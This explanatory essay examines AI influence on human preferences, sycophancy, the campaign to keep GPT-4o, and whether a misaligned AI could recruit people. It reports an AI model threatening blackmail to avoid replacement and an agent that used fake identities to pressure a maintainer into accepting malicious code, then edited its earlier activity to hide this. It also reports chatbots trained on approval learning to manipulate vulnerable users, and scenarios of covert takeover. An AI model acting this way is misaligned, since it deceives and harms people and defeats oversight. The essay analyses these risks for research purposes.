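The usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards is the Markov decision process. It specifies the situations that can arise, the actions available, how each action changes the situation, and the reward for each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. If action *a* changes situation *s* to *s′*, the reward is R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). R never changes, so using it to represent people's wishes means assuming that those wishes never change.

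Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the situation, and the reward becomes R<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the same event can earn different rewards depending on θ. They say a system influences someone if θ changes differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

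In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows them to him, he will start to believe them and want more. Bob scores seeing them at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone. If only his original wishes count, the system should never show him conspiracy theories.

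The instruction "do what people want" is therefore ambiguous, because Bob wants one thing before the conversation and the opposite afterwards. The system could instead follow what he would want on reflection, but he may never reflect in that way, so someone else would have to work out what he would want. The mathematics doesn't determine which preferences to follow either. Suppose the example were about piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob were a child who hates practising now but will treasure it later. The numbers could stay the same, yet many people would approve of the influence.

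Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and all of them have a cost.

| Whose wishes count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Over time, the system gains by moving people to wishes that are easier to meet |
| The person's at the end | Any influence counts as good if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to wishes they would have outgrown |
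| Those the person would have had without the AI | The system gives up on helping people improve their wishes, and may still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and ignores later costs, as clickbait does |
| One chosen set, such as what the person would want on reflection | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
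| Those of every possible version of the person, who must all find the system at least as good as inaction | If the versions disagree enough, the system can do nothing |

Even a system that serves only a person's starting wishes can harm them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his starting wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

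Existing systems already apply some of these answers. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow people's wishes at each moment, while training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles following the wishes they have once the reply is complete. Neither training method penalises a system for influencing people in ways they come to like.

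The framework's examples are very simple, and it assumes that the system knows people's wishes and how they change. It also can't directly represent a wish about one's own wishes, such as wanting to be talked out of smoking. That is a serious gap, because people seek out teachers and therapists partly to be changed. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem in theory.

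### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

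| Setting | What simulated users approved of | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To claim the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The short-term pleasure of the choice, which raised later ratings | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
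| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting is closest to the runner example, because its users were undecided and the chatbot learned to influence their choice. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly learned to endorse what users already wanted or believed.

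The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting respond sensibly, so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged harm only with them. Some invented ratings show why. If good advice earns 6 from everyone, while harmful encouragement earns 9 from 2% of users and 0 from the rest, the average ratings are

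- good advice for everyone: 6
- harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 = 0.18
- harmful encouragement for the 2% only: (0.98 × 6) + (0.02 × 9) = 6.06.

Targeting the 2% gives the highest average, but only by 0.06, so a developer looking at averages would hardly notice the targeting. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily) didn't reveal it either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

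Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total, though it improved test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

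When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes proposed manipulating users for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at a reply, so these passages may not show intent, and Williams and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from them.

The experiments show that models can learn through training to exploit a weakness in how people give approval. They don't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers built them into the simulated users. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and the largest model tested, a version of Gemma 2, had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people rating them on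 factual and coding questions. That study makes the general result more believable, although its raters weren't asking for advice about their own lives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a similar failure in a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

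The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It believes that the new signal, together with other changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because of those other changes, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

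In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

This is good evidence that rewarding approval can help push a widely used model in a direction its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence that such a model changes what people want, because OpenAI didn't report whether anyone's wishes had changed, and a chatbot can also win approval by agreeing with what people already want.

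### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some customers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, the company said it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

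Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Campaigners replied that free users couldn't select it and that ChatGPT often switched paying users to another model. Even 0.1% of 500 million people would be 500,000.

The campaign used many of the methods of an ordinary protest movement. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026) reports that supporters threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese news site ITHome. Some campaigners were by then asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) so that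 others could run it, though a petition for that had only 472 signatures.

Attachment was a common motive but not the only one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 11% of the posts clear enough to analyse were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else could adequately replace it. A post could give two reasons.

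In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that complained little or not at all about losing a choice. The coercive group is small, but the difference fits Lai's argument that losing a choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

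The removal also made it easier for users to act together. They lost the same thing at about the same time and could see one another's posts under a single hashtag. This created common knowledge among them, which private chats don't provide.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen whether or not the model has aims. A simpler explanation of the campaign to keep GPT-4o is that OpenAI trained it to give replies people liked, and some users grew attached to it and organised when the company took it away. People can campaign this way for something that has no aims, as television viewers have done to save cancelled series.

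Wu and Lai analysed what users posted, not what GPT-4o had told them, so their studies can't show whether the model asked anyone to campaign. Better evidence of intent would be conversations in which GPT-4o brought up its retirement and steered people towards protest, including people who had shown no interest in protesting. Encouraging someone who already planned to protest would be weak evidence, because a sycophantic model would probably also encourage a user who wanted it shut down.

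Attachment could still affect which models stay in use. If companies regularly keep the models that users defend, models that inspire attachment will last longer, even if no model acts to bring this about. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 is an example of this effect, and its retirement six months later shows the effect has limits.

### Models that learn from people who learned from models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way that training can change people. Developers train models on what people write, people pick up beliefs from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. The hypothesis is that this loop will reduce the variety of people's beliefs and eventually entrench false ones.

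Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her town's bridge seems unsafe. The developer trains the next version on conversations that include hers, and that version tells her the bridge may be unsafe. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot has only repeated her own opinion. She becomes more confident and says so in her next conversation, which the developer also uses for training.

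Qiu and colleagues turn this double counting into a mathematical model. A number of people, *n*, each make their own imperfect observations of some quantity and also consult one AI, which learns from all of them. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and *h* the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the repeated evidence by

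*n* × *a* × *h*.

If this number is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially and outweighs new observations, which accumulate at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side would cause lock-in.

Whether lock-in happens this easily depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If it averages them, so that each of the 100 people has a weight of 0.01, the formula reduces to *h*, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also doesn't show how far from the truth the group will end up. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human data, could move people back towards the truth.

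They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence that could correct them. They also may not update their beliefs as real people do.

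The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could study. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

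These results are suggestive at best. Something else may have changed when the updates arrived, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell. Qiu and colleagues also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone who has learned that a chatbot is good at essays on ethics may ask for more of them without changing any opinion.

Training on approval could work against this kind of lock-in if it produces chatbots that agree with every user. Qiu and colleagues expect many small echo chambers instead of one large one if future assistants adapt to each user. That would make it harder for people to act together than if they all shared one belief, even a false one.

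Randomised experiments could separate these possibilities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers are best placed to run them. But outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some people, then compare what the two groups come to believe.

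## Whether an AI with its own long-term aims could recruit people

People campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and nobody has shown that the model asked them to. Bostrom's scenario goes further, because in it an AI has a plan of its own and wins human support for it. The argument that this could happen rests on four premises:

1. Some AI system has lasting misaligned aims.
2. Human help would be useful to it.
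3. It can win that help by persuasion.
4. Enough people help before others notice and stop them.

All four premises have to be true, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise seems fairly likely. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true for one system would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If developers built 20 such systems and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 72%. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the chances would not be independent, and the true figure would lie between 6% and 72%.

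### Why human help would be useful

An instrumental goal is something useful for many different ends, as money is for most people. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to share a few such goals. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it could then play no more games. It will try to get more computing power because that would help it play better. It will also protect its current goal, because its future self might stop playing chess if given a different one.

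Human help fits the same pattern, because people control much of what an AI would need, including money, buildings, passwords and the authority to approve things. Omohundro's later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), lists trade, manipulation, theft and violence as ways to get resources that others hold. Trade could make persuasion unnecessary, because an AI with money could hire people for ordinary jobs, and they might never learn who their employer was.

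*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two separate claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system may have goals that people would not approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent systems with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom thinks Omohundro's word for these intermediate goals, "drive", is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without any urge to do so, because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

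By the same reasoning, an AI would seek human help only when the help was worth the risk. Suppose it has a 20% chance of achieving its aim alone and a 50% chance with a helper, but there is a probability *r* that the person it asks will report it, in which case it fails completely. Asking is worthwhile only if

0.5 × (1 − *r*) > 0.2,

which means that *r* must be below 60%. A system could therefore benefit from human help and still never ask for it.

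The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to challenge the general claim. He considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival, improvement or resources. Critics reply that these things matter because they help an agent pursue its goals later, and that Gallow's models leave out choices that have this effect. The dispute may not settle much about real systems, because their aims come from training and are not random. Omohundro himself described the drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so developers may be able to prevent them.

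Needing human help also limits what an AI can do. If it can't run power stations and chip factories without people, it has to keep those people willing to work. A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, asked what such a system would do with its influence. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the rollout of robots that could replace human workers, and only then take over. Bostrom's scenario has a similar covert phase, in which the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares. The plan is coherent, but it would probably take years, and people could discover it at any point.

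### Whether any system has aims of its own

Experimenters often choose the aim that a model argues for. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI told models to argue for harmful things and recorded whether they tried, not whether they succeeded. When told to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments. This was an attempt at recruitment, but the researchers chose the cause.

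A test of Claude Opus 4 came closer to revealing an aim that nobody had assigned. Anthropic described it in the model's system card (2025), a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Claude played an assistant at an invented company and read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. Even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, it did so in 84% of trials. When it had more options, it tended to email pleas to decision-makers instead.

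Nobody had told Claude to preserve itself, but its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and the scenario left it little choice except to make the threat or accept replacement. Claude may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since models learn from human writing, in which many threatened characters plead or blackmail. The explanation would hardly matter to a person receiving the threat, but it matters a great deal for recruitment, because a plan that takes months needs an aim that lasts from one conversation to the next. The same system card reported no significant signs of coherent hidden goals.

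### The pressure on an open-source maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent pressured a real person without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was running agents on a simulated hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

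The maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI's monitoring then flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it, and only narrowly.

The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them to run harmful code. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

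The incident is good evidence that human help can be useful to an AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems have aims of their own. The agent tried to get one person's approval because it needed that approval to complete the exercise AISI had given it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that those outsiders were real. This is close to what Omohundro predicted for the chess robot, where an ordinary goal leads to harmful behaviour because nobody has ruled that behaviour out.

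The incident also suggests how an aim could outlast a single run. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used the accounts. Models often start a new task with no memory of the last one, but notes like these could carry a plan forward. These agents needed no aim of their own to cooperate, because AISI had given them all the same one.

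The premise about lasting misaligned aims has the least evidence of the four. Better evidence would be a model that kept working towards the same unrequested end in unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at the task it had been given. Training can produce tendencies that no developer intended, such as seeking approval, but trying to please whoever is in the conversation is not a long-term plan. A system with hidden aims would have reason to conceal them during tests, so clean results can't rule them out. Clean results don't support the premise either, because a system without such aims would also produce them.

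The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. This judgement was mainly about ability and was made before the incident at AISI.

### From a conversation to a recruit

Researchers who compared AI with debaters and canvassers say the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" AI will persuade (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). Their contests can't show whether an AI could recruit people on its own behalf. Participants were paid for a conversation of 10 or 15 minutes, and most of the effect on their opinions later faded. A recruit has to keep helping for weeks or months, perhaps at some risk, and often without telling the friends and colleagues who might talk them out of it.

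Longer contact could make persuasion more effective. Someone who talks to an assistant every day gives it hundreds of chances to persuade them again as the effect fades, and friends and partners probably influence people more than strangers do. Evolution gives us a reason to doubt that people are easy to recruit, because anyone whom a stranger could easily turn against their own interests would have been at a serious disadvantage. But this argument applies better to brief contact with someone untrustworthy than to a companion that has given good advice for a year. No experiment has followed people through such a relationship while an AI gradually asked more of them.

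An average effect is also a poor guide to recruitment, because a recruiter may need only a few unusually willing people. Suppose 1 in 100,000 users of a popular assistant would help it do something seriously wrong. An experiment with 5,000 people would probably include none of them, but an assistant with 500 million users would have 5,000 such users.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that people whom an AI could recruit already exist. It cites cases of "AI psychosis", in which people acted in the interest of chatbot personas and against their own earlier behaviour, sometimes ruining their lives. The essay accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. These are the closest recorded cases to sustained recruitment, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the behaviour the chatbots caused. People with delusions are also likely to attract attention,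 which would make them poor recruits for a secret plan.

An AI might get better at recruiting with practice. Kokotajlo (2020), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, pointed out that AI can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, so it could refine strategies that humans never have enough data to perfect. This advantage should be greatest when the result is immediate, such as a signature on a petition. An AI would need months to learn whether a recruit stays loyal, and each failure could expose the attempt.

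### Three ways to get help

An AI with its own aims could campaign openly, influence a few powerful people in secret, or wait while people came to depend on it.

| Route | Whom it has to win over | What it has to hide | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advocacy | Many people | Its motive | The campaign to keep GPT-4o, with no sign that the model led it |
| Hidden influence | A few people with authority | Its motive and its methods | The fake identities used on the maintainer, who refused |
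| Slow dependence | Organisations that adopt AI for their own reasons | Perhaps nothing | Governments' growing use of AI |

An AI could recruit people through open advocacy. Suppose an AI that wants more computing power campaigns for cheap electricity. Its supporters may get the lower bills they want, and every argument it gives them may be true, but they don't share its aim. This route relies on something AI did well in the petition experiments, getting people to act on views they already held, and a visible crowd of supporters could start a cascade. But a public campaign attracts opponents, and the AI can ask only for things that the cause plausibly requires, so supporters might vote for a new power station but few would give the AI the passwords to it.

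Human movements could use the same methods even if no AI had aims of its own. Kokotajlo expected ideological movements to use persuasion tools to keep their followers and win new ones, probably leaving fewer, more powerful ideologies. He thought that the tools would improve gradually and that defences would improve too. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend).

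*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI tries to make a politician stop trusting a longtime adviser. The AI has usually been right. When the politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it suggests that the adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report, a flood of emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff seem to support this, but much of the evidence traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI offers only the weakest counterarguments.

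The politician has good reason to trust an adviser that is usually right, and this claim looks no different from the true ones. In the contest with human experts, listeners mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which makes the story more believable. But covert arguments from a chatbot hardly changed people's views in Kalla's eight-week experiment, and that counts against it. Neither experiment involved someone whose career depended on the answer. A politician with so much to lose could also ask the adviser directly, or have someone outside the office check the report.

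*Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could help several ambitious people to gain power, then concentrate on those who made progress. It cites Lenin and Napoleon as evidence that a person can take over a country. But they had parties and armies, and many others with the same ambition failed. The essay proposes backing several people at once because it accepts that most fail, but each extra ally is another person who could reveal the plan. An ally also has his own aims, and once in office he might decide that the AI was a liability and have it switched off.

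*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence without any AI planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so.

Suppose a town council has an AI draft its budget. In the first year, officials check every line. By the fifth, they read the AI's own summary instead, and nobody on the staff could prepare a budget without it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could influence how the town spends its money without having recruited anyone. Discovering this might not be enough to fix it, because the council would have to rebuild the skills it had lost.

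AI is spreading through governments. *Powerful misaligned AIs* cites US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But an organisation can use AI without depending on it, and can stop using it if it can still do the work itself. People also own and run these systems, so power lost by the public might pass to companies and officials rather than to AI. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* similarly suggests that institutions' own use of AI may harm democracy more than AI's persuasive abilities do.

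Slow dependence could happen even if no AI ever has aims of its own, so evidence for it is a separate reason for concern and doesn't strengthen the four-premise argument.

### Whether others would notice and resist

Recruiting many people makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 1% chance of reporting it and a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help. After *n* approaches, the chance that nobody has reported it is 0.99ⁿ.

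| People approached | Chance that nobody reports it | Expected number of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 |

By the time the AI could expect a single recruit, someone would almost certainly have reported it. These rates are invented, and an AI could improve its odds by choosing people carefully or starting with requests too harmless to report. People might also dismiss the first few reports as misunderstandings. But a company that runs a chatbot can keep and search its conversations, whereas human conspirators can meet without leaving a record.

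People also resist anyone who tries to gain power over them. *Slightly super persuasion will do* recounts a friend's argument that the market for power is mostly efficient. Many people want power, so anyone who starts to accumulate it faces competition, and society, unlike software, adapts to new tricks. The essay replies that revolutions succeed in times of crisis, and that an AI could wait for a crisis or help cause one. Waiting is risky, however, because developers replace their models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than two years after releasing it, so a model with a ten-year plan would need its successors to share its aims.

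*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale, partly because most people will go on consuming little political news. This is a good reason to doubt that open advocacy would work, since it needs large numbers of people, but it applies less to hidden influence, which may need only a handful of officials.

Rival AI systems could expose a deceptive AI's campaign. In the conspiracy experiments, a second AI corrected false beliefs within minutes, but the researchers had given it the full transcript. *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that a rival would need both a reason to expose the lie and access to the evidence, and that systems with different goals might still cooperate. Even if two AIs argued openly, people could side with the one they already trusted, or decide that AIs often disagree and carry on as before. Exposure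 isn't guaranteed, but any other system that saw the deceptive AI's work might still reveal it. If companies and governments use AI from several developers, hiding a campaign from all those systems should be much harder than hiding it from one.

The essay also argues that people who distrust a very capable AI and check everything will fall behind competitors who trust it. That may be true for a trading firm, where speed is worth money. It is less convincing for courts and legislatures, which are slow partly by design and don't lose their authority to faster rivals.

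Persuasion may also be a poor choice for an AI that has other options. Bostrom's list of useful abilities includes hacking and making money as well as social manipulation, and *Slightly super persuasion will do* predicts that an AI would find much faster ways to gain power than working through human allies. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that much greater intelligence would bring correspondingly greater power. He asks whether a superintelligent machine might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

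An AI can also combine these routes. The agent in AISI's test was trying to solve a hacking exercise, and it turned to persuasion because a person had to approve its code before the code could enter the project. As software becomes harder to break into, AI agents may put more of this pressure on the people who can approve changes.

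## Tests, rules and design limits on AI manipulation

Developers can test a model for manipulation by counting how often it uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) or by measuring how much it changes people's beliefs and actions (its efficacy). Counting is much easier, because software can search thousands of transcripts for the techniques, while measuring changes in belief takes thousands of people. If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could rely on the easier test.

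### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in a study that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and asked each to consider a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented health supplements.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. In the "explicit steering" group, people talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" group, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read one-sided cards instead.

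People rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started on the other side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or in agreement counted if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Everyone then had chances to act on their view. These percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
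|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. Among card readers who could switch funds, 153 did and 282 didn't, so the odds of switching were 0.54. With non-explicit steering, 314 switched and 190 didn't, so the odds were 1.65. The odds ratio is therefore about 3, although the share of people who switched less than doubled, from 35% to 62%.

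Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where people rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Its built-in health safeguards may have made it follow its instructions more rigidly. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and this made the AI look weaker by comparison.

Results from India also differed significantly from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests a model only on Americans can't assume the results hold elsewhere.

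The actions were small, and the charities that asked for donations didn't exist. The differences between groups in policy donations and in both health actions could easily have been due to chance.

### Why frequent manipulation did not reliably persuade

The researchers used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around someone, and sowing doubt about someone's own perception. The model detected at least one of them in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies without it.

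The model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%. A standard calculation gives an interval of about −3 to 10 percentage points for that difference. Manipulation might have helped somewhat, but its effect did not grow nearly as much as its use.

Explicit steering produced more switching of views on health and more strengthening of existing views on finance. But the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether manipulation caused those differences.

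Some techniques may put people off. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with smaller changes in belief, while vilifying a group and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were correlated with larger ones. But the cause could run the other way if the model turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Alternatively, the ordinary arguments, which both versions gave at length, may account for most of the persuasion.

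The counts of manipulative replies are uncertain. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set chosen to include many borderline cases. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones. When a language model played the participant, 64.5% of replies were manipulative with explicit steering and 22.3% without, more than double the rates with real people.

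Some tests involve no listener. *CogManip* (2026) put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each and had an AI judge score their replies for 15 manipulative strategies. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, scored clearly higher than the rest. They also ranked among the more capable models on a general leaderboard, which the paper interprets as a sign that manipulation risk may grow with capability. GPT-5.4 was an exception, with high capability but a lower manipulation score.

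A test like this is a reasonable way to look for process harm, meaning damage to a person's autonomy. It can't show which model would change the most minds. A developer that trained its model to stop using guilt and fear might improve the model's score without making it any less persuasive. The eight techniques in the DeepMind study also don't include selective use of true facts, so a model could mislead people that way and the test could still find no manipulation.

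### What developers have committed to

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. It includes an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that would reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google would then have to write a safety case before releasing the model widely. The threshold has no number, so the company has to judge how much change is "substantial". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, criticises the whole framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

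By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The first version had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

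OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and persuasion doesn't meet all of these criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which criteria persuasion fails. But a manipulated election would fit this definition of severe harm badly, and opinions usually change too slowly to count as immediate harm.

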